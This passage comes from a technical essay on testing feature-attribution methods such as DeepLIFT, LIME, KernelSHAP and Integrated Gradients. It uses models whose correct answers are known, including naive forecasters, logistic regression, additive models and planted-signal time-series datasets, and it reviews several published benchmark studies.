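Lee and colleagues traced the error by comparing Captum's code with the original description of DeepLIFT. That description says users may prefer to explain the logits instead of the probabilities, and should then normalise the result. Normalising means subtracting an input's average contribution across all classes. Captum did the reverse: it normalised when explaining the probabilities and skipped the step when explaining the logits. Lee and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

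| What DeepLIFT explained | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, Captum's default | 62.9 |
| Logits, without normalisation | 0.991 |
| Logits, with normalisation | 0.000 |

The middle figure isn't really an error. In the example above, the common input adds 2 to each logit, so 2 is its correct contribution to a logit. Subtracting its average contribution across the three classes, also 2, leaves zero, which is its correct contribution to the probabilities.

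Testing only the trained version of this classifier would not have revealed the problem with DeepLIFT, whose mask error there was 0.002, lower than the 0.006 for Integrated Gradients. The weighted-sum network would not have revealed it either, since DeepLIFT's error there was zero. A naive forecaster could not have revealed it because it has no softmax. These figures are for the version of Captum that Lee and colleagues tested in 2025, so anyone using DeepLIFT on a classifier should rerun the test on their installed version.

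### Logistic regression and naive Bayes

An older study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), reported much worse results on models that are almost as simple. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on 20 tabular datasets and explained each classifier's log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being in a class and the probability of not being in it. For logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so each input's score in the answer key is its weight times its value.

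Naive Bayes, the other classifier, estimates how common each input value is within each class. Its log odds are also a sum with one term per input. Each term is the logarithm of how much more common the value is in one class than in the other. (The "naive" in the name refers to treating the inputs as independent and has nothing to do with naive forecasters.)

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one input with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. It scored each method mainly by the rank correlation between its absolute attributions and the absolute values in the key. With standardised inputs, LIME averaged 0.50 and KernelSHAP 0.40 on logistic regression. KernelSHAP's correlation was −0.30 on a travel insurance dataset. For naive Bayes, LIME scored −0.26 on a spam dataset.

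The ranking of the methods also depended on the score. LPI did best by rank correlation for both classifiers, while LIME did best by cosine and Euclidean similarity. And it depended on how the researchers had rescaled the inputs before training, as these average rank correlations show:

| Rescaling | Where zero lies | Logistic regression: LIME, KernelSHAP, LPI | Naive Bayes: LIME, KernelSHAP, LPI |
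|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Mean | 0.50, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.63 |
| Robust | Median | 0.32, 0.62, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.63 |
| Min-max | Minimum | 0.15, 0.40, 0.17 | 0.64, 0.41, 0.63 |

On logistic regression, KernelSHAP ranked last of the three methods when the inputs were standardised and first under either of the other rescalings, whichever similarity score was used. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed with the rescaling. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues leave open why the rescaling mattered so much, and why it mattered mainly for logistic regression.

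The reference value probably explains much of this. Weight times value is the contribution relative to zero, and each rescaling puts zero in a different place. KernelSHAP measures contributions relative to its background data, so its results match the key only if that background lies near zero. The naive Bayes key doesn't have this problem because it uses the ratio of how common a value is in two classes, and shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change that ratio.

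The results for individual datasets fit this explanation. On the spam dataset, KernelSHAP's correlation for logistic regression rose from 0.24 with standardised inputs to 0.97 with robust scaling, which puts zero at the median. On a cancer survival dataset, it rose from 0.38 to 0.96. We would expect these increases if KernelSHAP's reference was close to each input's median, although the study doesn't test that.

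A mismatch of this kind can give a perfect explainer a very low score. In the earlier comparison of reference values, the moving average's contributions shrink from lag 1 to lag 3 when the reference is zero, but their absolute values grow when the reference is the last observation, so the rank correlation between these two correct answers is −1.

The reference value doesn't explain everything. Under the study's formula, LPI returns weight × (mean − value) for a weighted sum. With standardised inputs the mean is zero, so the absolute values should match the key exactly. Yet LPI's correlation was only 0.78 on a dataset of four banknote measurements. Either the code differed from the formula or something else in the comparison was wrong. The tracing steps that worked for DeepLIFT would have helped find the cause.

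The journal version, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), added linear regression. Rahnama's blog post summarising it, *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS*, says LIME and KernelSHAP explained linear regression faithfully but failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. The linear regression result agrees with XAI-Units. The failure on logistic regression is odd if the methods were explaining log odds, because LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, and the log odds of a logistic regression are identical to the output of a linear regression with the same weights. Any difference in accuracy would have to come from the data, the settings or the answer key.

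### A key made of coefficients

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) also used logistic regression in *OpenXAI*, but their answer key contains only the coefficients. It therefore describes sensitivity, while the previous study's key describes contribution. They scored six explainers on up to 1,000 test rows from each of eight datasets.

On data about home equity loan applicants, three methods had a rank correlation of 1 with the key: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. LIME scored 0.95, while gradient times input and SHAP each scored only 0.29. On a diabetes dataset, those last two each scored −0.05, no better than random numbers. Agarwal and colleagues say such findings can help identify the limitations of explanation methods.

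Most of these scores reflect only whether a method measures the output's sensitivity to each input or each input's contribution to the output. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so a gradient method could hardly fail. Integrated Gradients normally reports contributions, but the researchers switched off its final multiplication by the inputs, so it measured sensitivity instead. Gradient times input and SHAP still reported contributions, so the coefficients were the wrong standard for judging them.

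LIME's shortfall is more informative because LIME should have come close to 1. The researchers had turned off its binning, so it was estimating sensitivities. It reached 0.99 on two health datasets but only 0.88 on an income dataset. Sampling noise could explain the gap, since LIME drew 1,000 altered copies per explanation, but the study did not test this by varying that number.

OpenXAI also contains a synthetic dataset and a proof that the most accurate possible model will follow the data's ground truth. The logistic regression was right on 82% of that dataset's test rows and a neural network on 90%, so the proof doesn't cover the logistic regression. Scoring explanations against the model's own coefficients avoids this problem.

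### Models that add up curves

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, used models that add up separate effects, as a weighted sum does, but an effect can be curved or involve several inputs at once. They generated 2,000 random formulas of this kind and also trained additive models on real data.

KernelSHAP measures each effect relative to a reference value, its average, so they added the average back before scoring. For a weighted sum, this turns weight × (value − mean) into weight × value. If a model contains an effect of two inputs together, their algorithm compares the combined credit for those inputs with the combined effect, because the model doesn't define a correct way to split it.

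The table shows the average cosine distance between the explanations and the key. The distance is 0 when an explanation gives the contributions in the right proportions, 1 when it is unrelated to the key and 2 when it points in the opposite direction. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up smooth curves, and the additive networks add up the outputs of smaller networks.

| Data and model | KernelSHAP | shapr | LIME |
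|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices, additive network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| Reoffending risk, GAM | 0.000 | not run | 0.781 |
| Reoffending risk, additive network | 0.001 | not run | 0.062 |
| Home equity loans, GAM | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 |
| Home equity loans, additive network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 |

KernelSHAP was almost perfect with the corrected reference value. This makes it more likely that its poor performance on logistic regression had to do with the reference value.

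The R package shapr did worse than KernelSHAP in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests. A difference is to be expected because shapr computes conditional values, which take account of the relationships between inputs, while the answer key is based on what the model does with each input. Carmichael and Scheirer found shapr's worse result surprising because it takes account of those relationships.

LIME's errors on the GAMs probably also came from how the researchers calculated each contribution, which was to multiply LIME's slope by the input's value. This works for a straight line through zero but not for a curve. For example, if an effect is the square of an input and the input is 3, the correct contribution is 9. The slope at that point is 6, so the researchers' method gives 6 × 3 = 18.

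One input in the Boston data is calculated from the share of Black residents in a town. For every town, LIME reported roughly the input's average contribution, so a user would not have seen how the network's price estimates varied with it. KernelSHAP recovered the pattern closely.

On the random formulas, errors grew with the number of inputs and with the number and complexity of interactions. The comparison between methods is less reliable for these formulas because each method failed to run on some of them. KernelSHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%. LIME appeared to improve as the number of inputs grew, but only because the large formulas it could explain were the simpler ones. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, a later paper on the same approach, concludes that all the explainers eventually fail.

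### What the weighted-sum result means for a naive forecaster

These studies contain fewer proven faults in explainers than their scores suggest. The clear cases are the misplaced normalisation in DeepLIFT, the shrinkage caused by LIME's lasso penalty, KernelSHAP's errors from sampling too few subsets, and the zero credit that gradient methods give to inputs that cancel out. Many other low scores may have arisen because the explainer and the answer key used different reference values, orders or definitions of importance.

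Of the four, only the lasso penalty caused errors on a plain weighted sum. The naive forecaster is an especially simple weighted sum, so given the XAI-Units result, several methods should match the answer key for the quantity they report when the reference is fixed. These are Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP, LIME without a penalty or binning, and gradient-based contribution methods that let the user set the reference. If one of them doesn't match, the tester should suspect the software, the settings or the answer key before the method's design.

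KernelSHAP's regression estimates one attribution per lag, so a window of 24 lags requires about 24 different subsets of lags, even for a naive forecaster. With fewer subsets, many sets of attributions fit the sampled outputs equally well, and the software may return one that credits unused lags. Increasing the number of samples shows whether too few subsets caused this error.

The XAI-Units score would also need changing, because it averages the squared error over all inputs and only one input matters to a naive forecaster. Suppose the forecaster has 24 lags as inputs, and an explainer gives lag 1 a contribution of 18 instead of 20 but is otherwise correct. The mean squared error is 4/24, or 0.17. With six lags, the same mistake gives 0.67. The signed error for each lag does not shrink as lags are added.

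An explanation method that scores perfectly on the XAI-Units network is still worth testing on the naive forecaster. The network has ten unordered inputs and a single output, so testing on it can't reveal reversed lags, misaligned horizons or a background sample drawn from the wrong windows. Those errors arise in the forecasting software around the explainer, so a test has to run through that software to find them.

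## What a pass proves and which tests should follow

A failure on the naive forecaster is stronger evidence than a pass. Many explainers are said to work on any model, and one clear counterexample refutes that claim, while a pass only adds one case in which it holds. The naive forecaster is a fair counterexample even for neural networks, because a network with the right weights computes exactly the same thing.

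Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues use a practical version of this argument to defend their tests on simple classifiers. They say an explainer that fails a simple task is very unlikely to do well on complex ones, so simple tests let researchers reject bad candidates early. Candidates that pass still need further testing.

"Very unlikely" is stronger than the logic supports. A failure shows that an explainer can be wrong, but not how often it will be wrong on the complex model. Reversed lag labels will spoil every explanation that goes through the same code, but a tree surrogate that can't match a record high will spoil only the explanations of record highs. A tester should therefore find the cause of a failure before discarding the explainer.

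### What a one-input rule leaves untested

The naive forecaster has no interactions between inputs, no thresholds that change an input's effect, and no inputs that can stand in for each other. Testing on the seasonal-naive, moving-average and drift forecasters reveals faults that testing on the naive forecaster misses, but these forecasters are also weighted sums, so each lag adds its own amount regardless of the others.

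Two crude explainers pass on every weighted sum. One replaces a single lag at a time with its reference value and records how far the forecast falls. The other multiplies the gradient at the actual values by each lag's distance from its reference value. The table shows the results of both for the naive forecaster and two slightly harder ones, using 120 and 110 as the last two values and 100 as the reference value.

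| Forecaster | Forecast | Shapley values: lag 1, lag 2 | Removing one lag at a time | Gradient × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 120 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Last value, capped at 115 | 115 | 15, 0 | 15, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Larger of the last two values | 120 | 15, 5 | 10, 0 | 20, 0 |

The capped forecaster's output is constant when its only input is above 115, so the gradient method gives that input no credit there, as in the earlier example of a function that levels off.

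With the larger-of-two forecaster, removing lag 1 lowers the forecast by 10, because the forecast then equals lag 2, which is 110. Removing lag 2 changes nothing, so removal accounts for only 10 of the 20 points between the forecast and the forecast at the reference values. The gradient method's attributions of 20 to lag 1 and 0 to lag 2 are defensible here, since Integrated Gradients gives the same values.

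Redundant inputs also cause problems for rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They write that ranking a collinear pair reduces to a coin flip. The proof comes with 305 theorems checked in the Lean proof language.

Neighbouring lags in a slow-moving series are nearly collinear, so a trained model could rely on either with almost the same accuracy. Two training runs could then produce opposite importance rankings for the two lags, each correct for its own model. Testing on a naive forecaster with fixed weights doesn't expose this difficulty, because its formula uses lag 1 and not lag 2.

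### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that the blame problem affects almost every way of evaluating explanations. The problem is that an explainer's faults are hard to tell from the model's.

In one of the paper's examples, a network recognises a bird in a photograph. LIME marks the bird's body as important, and a tester blanks out those pixels to see whether the prediction changes. The prediction is still "bird", so LIME gets a poor score. But the blanked-out image is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's prediction may be unreliable rather than LIME's explanation.

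Other evaluations have a similar problem. Some researchers scramble a network's weights and expect the explanation to change, but a scrambled network may still compute something meaningful. Others ask people to predict a model's output from its explanation, but people may do badly because they misunderstand the data. According to Akhavan Rahnama, the only tests that avoid this problem are those that take the correct answer from a model simple enough to read.

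A test on a model with known logic judges explainers fairly only if its answer key is right. For logistic regression, the paper recommends the same key as the earlier study, weight times value. That key assumes a reference of zero, so an explainer that uses a different reference would still score badly because of that assumption.

Akhavan Rahnama also raises two objections to tests on readable models. The first is that researchers developed explainers for opaque models, so success on a transparent one doesn't show that they will succeed on an opaque one. This is true, and it makes a pass weaker evidence, but it does little to excuse a failure, because LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling work only from a model's inputs and outputs. They follow the same procedure whether the model copies a number or is a large network.

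The second objection is that the result depends on how the tester measures similarity. The paper's example doesn't show this. It compares two explanations, (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12), with a correct answer of (0.32, 0.20, 0.42). The first is better on rank correlation, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, but the paper reports that the last two measures favour the second.

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank two explainers of the naive forecaster differently. The correct contributions are 20 for lag 1 and zero for the other lags. Suppose one explainer returns 10 for lag 1 and nothing else, and another returns 20 for lag 1 and 6 for lag 2. The second has the smaller Euclidean error, 6 compared with 10. But cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the contributions, so the first scores a perfect 1 and the second scores 0.96.

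A tester who knows the correct numbers can avoid choosing a similarity measure by requiring the explainer's value for every lag to be within a small tolerance of the correct one. Both explainers fail this test. The similarity measure matters only for ranking explainers that are all wrong to some degree.

### What correct attributions can leave unknown

Suppose an explainer passes every test and computes its attributions for the complex model perfectly. The attributions may still not answer the user's question.

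Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the reference. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

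For example, suppose the reference value is 100, the last observation is 120, and a user wants to know whether a slightly higher observation would raise the forecast. The naive forecaster returns 120. Another forecaster also uses only the last observation, but its forecast rises from 100 to 140 as the observation rises from 100 to 110, then falls to 120 as the observation rises from 110 to 120.

Both forecasters predict 120, and the correct contribution of lag 1 is +20 in both, so the attribution doesn't distinguish them. But raising the observation by 1 raises the naive forecast by 1 and lowers the other by 2. The theorem proves that complete and linear methods can fail this badly on a rich class of models, but not that they do so on every network.

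A user who knows that the forecaster is a weighted sum doesn't have this problem. If a value 20 above its reference contributes 20, its weight is 1, and that weight determines how the forecast responds to any change in the value. The naive forecaster therefore tests explainers in the case where their output is most useful.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other data more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are informative for linear functions, but not for functions that may have tiny wiggles around a straight line, because a wiggle can give the function any slope at a single point.

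Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values computed by the marginal approach are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. They also prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code. They recommend also reporting how simple or stable the model is when people need to rely on an explanation.

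These theorems concern what a user can learn from correct numbers, while a test on the naive forecaster checks whether the numbers are correct. A user with a specific question, such as how a higher last observation would change the forecast, can often answer it more directly by raising that observation and rerunning the forecaster.

### A network trained on a random walk

A good next test uses a trained network whose correct behaviour we still know approximately. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero, so the last value is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error at every horizon. A network trained on random walks with the real model's layers, scaling and training code should therefore learn something close to the naive forecaster.

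The network won't copy the naive forecaster exactly. Suppose the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the network learns to predict 0.9 times lag 1 plus 0.1 times lag 2. Its mean squared error one step ahead is 1.01, compared with 1 for the naive forecaster, so further training can reduce the error only slightly. Even an ordinary regression fitted to 1,000 steps will typically put a weight of about 0.03 on the wrong lag by chance.

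If the last two values are 120 and 119 and both reference values are 100, the correct contributions for this network are 18 and 1.9. A tester who expected 20 and 0 would blame the explainer for the network's mistake. Testers therefore need to measure how closely the network copies the last value before judging any explanation of the network.

A network that nearly matches the naive forecast on ordinary windows can differ from it more on windows that an explainer has altered. With 120 at lag 1 and 119 at lag 2, the network predicts 119.9, which is 0.1 away from the last value. If an explainer changes only lag 2, to 100, the network predicts 118, and the gap is 2. The tester should therefore also save every altered window that the explainer gives the network, and compare the network's output with that window's lag 1 value.

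The largest of these gaps, δ, sets the tolerance. Each step in a Shapley calculation subtracts one output from another, and each output is within δ of the naive forecaster's, so the network's correct attribution for any lag can differ from the naive answer by at most 2δ. If δ is 0.1, an attribution of 0.5 on lag 4 must be the explainer's error. If δ is 2, as above, the tolerance is 4, and the network needs more training before it can serve as a test.

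Gradient-based explainers need a different check, because of the wiggles that Günther and colleagues describe. Consider this forecaster, with the sine in radians:

forecast = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(500 × (x₁ − x₂))

The forecaster with the added wiggle never differs from the naive forecaster by more than 0.01, so its Shapley values are within 0.02 of the naive ones. But if the last two values are both 120 and their reference values are both 100, Integrated Gradients attributes 120 to lag 1 and −100 to lag 2. These attributions still add up to 20, and they are correct for this forecaster, because the wiggle has a slope of 5 in lag 1 and −5 in lag 2 everywhere on the line from the reference values to the actual values.

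A trained network is unlikely to behave so wildly, but close forecasts don't rule it out. The tester should also check the gradients along that line, which should be 1 for lag 1 and 0 for every other lag. If every gradient is within 0.01 of its correct value, the contribution of an input 20 away from its reference will be within 0.2 of the naive answer.

After 1,000 steps of this size, a walk is typically about 32 from its starting point, so the last part of one long walk may lie outside the range on which the network trained. Training on many short, independent walks avoids this problem.

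### TempShap: from a linear forecaster to redundant inputs

Zhao and colleagues tested their TempShap method in increasingly difficult stages. The first used DLinear, a forecaster that splits each window into a moving-average trend and a remainder, forecasts each linearly, and adds the two forecasts. DLinear learns its weights from training, but its forecast is still a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, so the earlier formula gives the correct contributions. They used each input's mean in the training data as the reference.

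They trained DLinear on hourly weather, the hourly oil temperature of electrical equipment, and daily exchange rates, using the past 24 steps to forecast the next 24. TempShap normally explains the forecast's error, but for this comparison they explained the forecast itself. Their version of Shapley sampling matched the closed-form answer on all three datasets, with a correlation of 1.000 and no error in the average position of the credit.

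A linear forecaster was enough to expose the error in a second estimator, which uses only subsets of inputs that are close together in a graph. Its correlations were 0.986, 0.916 and 0.871. Zhao and colleagues say it is biased because it leaves out most subsets. Leaving them out can't fully explain the error here, since adding an input to a weighted sum changes the forecast by the same amount in every subset. The way the estimator weights or combines the changes must also contribute.

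Zhao and colleagues say this comparison validates only the estimator, the procedure that approximates Shapley values. They rely on other experiments to validate TempShap's explanations of forecast errors. The comparison also doesn't show how many samples a more complex model needs. The next table gives the estimator's relative error when it explains forecast errors, measured against a run with 128 pairs of random orders. The LSTM is a recurrent neural network.

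| Model and data | 1 pair | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, all three datasets | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM, oil temperature | 6.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| LSTM, weather | 22.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Transformer, exchange rates | 175.3% | 36.4% | 25.9% |

A tester who chose one pair because it was exact for a linear forecaster would get mostly noise from the exchange-rate Transformer. This shows directly that a pass on a weighted sum doesn't carry over to the Transformer.

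The next stage used planted lags, as in the artificial dataset described earlier. This version had eight inputs over 24 time steps, numbered from 0 (the oldest). One input affected the target only at steps 8 to 11 and another only at steps 16 to 19, so the centres of their effects were 9.5 and 17.5. For an LSTM trained on this data, TempShap put the centres at 9.7 and 17.0 and ranked these two inputs highest. In further experiments, it reproduced effects designed to shrink by 15% with each step of the horizon.

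The estimated centres were within one time step of the true ones, but comparing centres is a lenient test. Both estimates are slightly too close to 11.5, the middle of the window. Spreading 8% to 10% of each input's credit evenly over the window would shift them by about the same amount. The cause could again be the network or the explainer.

The last stage concerned redundant inputs. Two inputs were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target, and six others were pure noise. Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy the model lost when both copies were missing, then calculated what share of that joint value each method credited to the pair:

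| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Removing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

The 50% can arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster averages two copies that are both 20 above their reference value, and the outcome is also 20 above. With both copies present, the error is zero. Removing one makes the forecast 10 too low, for a squared error of 100, and removing both gives a squared error of 400. One-at-a-time removal therefore credits each copy with 100, for a total of 200, which is half the joint value. Adding a copy reduces the squared error by 300 if it is added first and by 100 if it is added second. A Shapley calculation averages these reductions, so each copy gets 200 and the pair gets the full 400.

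Testing on the naive forecaster could not have revealed this weakness, because that forecaster has only one input to remove. Testing on a moving average of the two copies would not have revealed it either if the tester had explained the forecast instead of the error. In that case, removing either copy lowers the forecast by 10 and removing both lowers it by 20, so the separate effects add up to the combined effect.

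Even exactly calculated Shapley values can give a strange answer if the units are badly chosen. When the researchers treated each input's whole history as a single unit and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the pair received 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 points. Treating each time step separately had given about 100%.

The method of filling in absent inputs also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers deleted inputs in order of importance and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. TempShap's ranking beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs when they replaced the deleted values with the mean, but in only 11 of 27 when they used values consistent with the remaining inputs.

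### Planted signals

Tests that plant a signal in artificial data can be run on any trained model, including ones too complex to read. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package for building such tests. Each artificial series is made by adding a feature that occupies a limited stretch of time to a background, such as noise, a seasonal pattern or a random walk. The package records where the feature is and scores explanations by how well their credit overlaps with it. The package is designed for classification, where the feature indicates which class a series belongs to, so a forecasting test would need a different target.

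In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used the same approach and found a problem with the scores. They built eight datasets in which two classes differed only in the strength or length of a planted feature. They trained two kinds of neural network and explained the networks with gradients, Integrated Gradients and one-at-a-time removal.

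One score measured how well the credit overlapped with the planted feature. The other, which can be computed without knowing the feature, measured how much faster the network lost confidence when the researchers overwrote the highest-ranked time points first instead of the lowest-ranked. The overlap score was better for the class with the stronger or longer feature in seven of the eight datasets, but the confidence score was better for the other class in six of the eight. Within each dataset and class, the average rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.18 and 0.29.

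Baer and colleagues conclude that the two scores may measure different things. Their detailed results also show that the overlap score depends on the network. For plain gradients on the class with the stronger pulse, it was 0.31 with one network and 0.75 with the other, using the same data. The network with the higher score was less accurate (72% compared with 90%).

In one dataset, the planted feature may not have held all the useful information. The feature was a raised level that lasted for 20% of the series in the first class and 40% in the second, and the researchers standardised the data before training. If they standardised each series separately, a longer raised stretch would push the rest of the series further down. Points outside the feature would average about −0.31 in the first class and −0.57 in the second, so a network could tell the classes apart partly from the background.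 This may be why explanations for the second class overlapped with the feature barely more than random ones did, though Baer and colleagues suggest instead that the explanations focused on the points where the level changed.

Zhao and Ma brought the idea closer to forecasting with a feature-injection test. They worked with daily sales for 70 combinations of Walmart store and department, and used a tree surrogate to explain an ensemble of forecasting models. To create a known effect, they added an artificial price to the data and changed demand to match. In their illustration, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 lowers its demand from 102 to 92. They retrained the surrogate on the altered data and found a correlation of 0.961 between TreeSHAP's attributions for the price and the effect they had added.

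This is good evidence that the surrogate and TreeSHAP together can recover the direction and relative size of a simple effect. The correlation doesn't test whether the attributed amounts are correct, and the paper notes that the attributions and the true effects were on different scales. It also says that the result covers only the added input's main effect, not interactions among the original inputs. Because the paper describes retraining only the surrogate, the result doesn't show that the ensemble itself had learned to use the price.

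Tests with planted signals share this weakness, because researchers know what they put into the data but not what the trained model uses. The same problem affected the artificial electricity loads used to check SHAPformer. Baer notes the usual defence, that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if nothing else in the data separates the classes. But Baer also warns that the model may use an unintended difference between the classes instead, such as in the overall statistics of the series.

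A tester can check this before scoring any explanation. Replacing the planted feature with fresh background should reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, while replacing the background and keeping the feature should leave accuracy almost unchanged. For a forecaster, changing only the planted input should move the forecast by roughly the planted amount. In the price example, the tester would raise the price by $1 and rerun the ensemble, not just the surrogate.

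A model that passes these checks may still use only part of the feature. For example, a network might detect a raised level from its two edges alone, and a correct explanation would then give no credit to the points between them. That explanation would still place 100% of its credit inside the planted stretch, but a score that requires credit along the whole stretch would penalise it.
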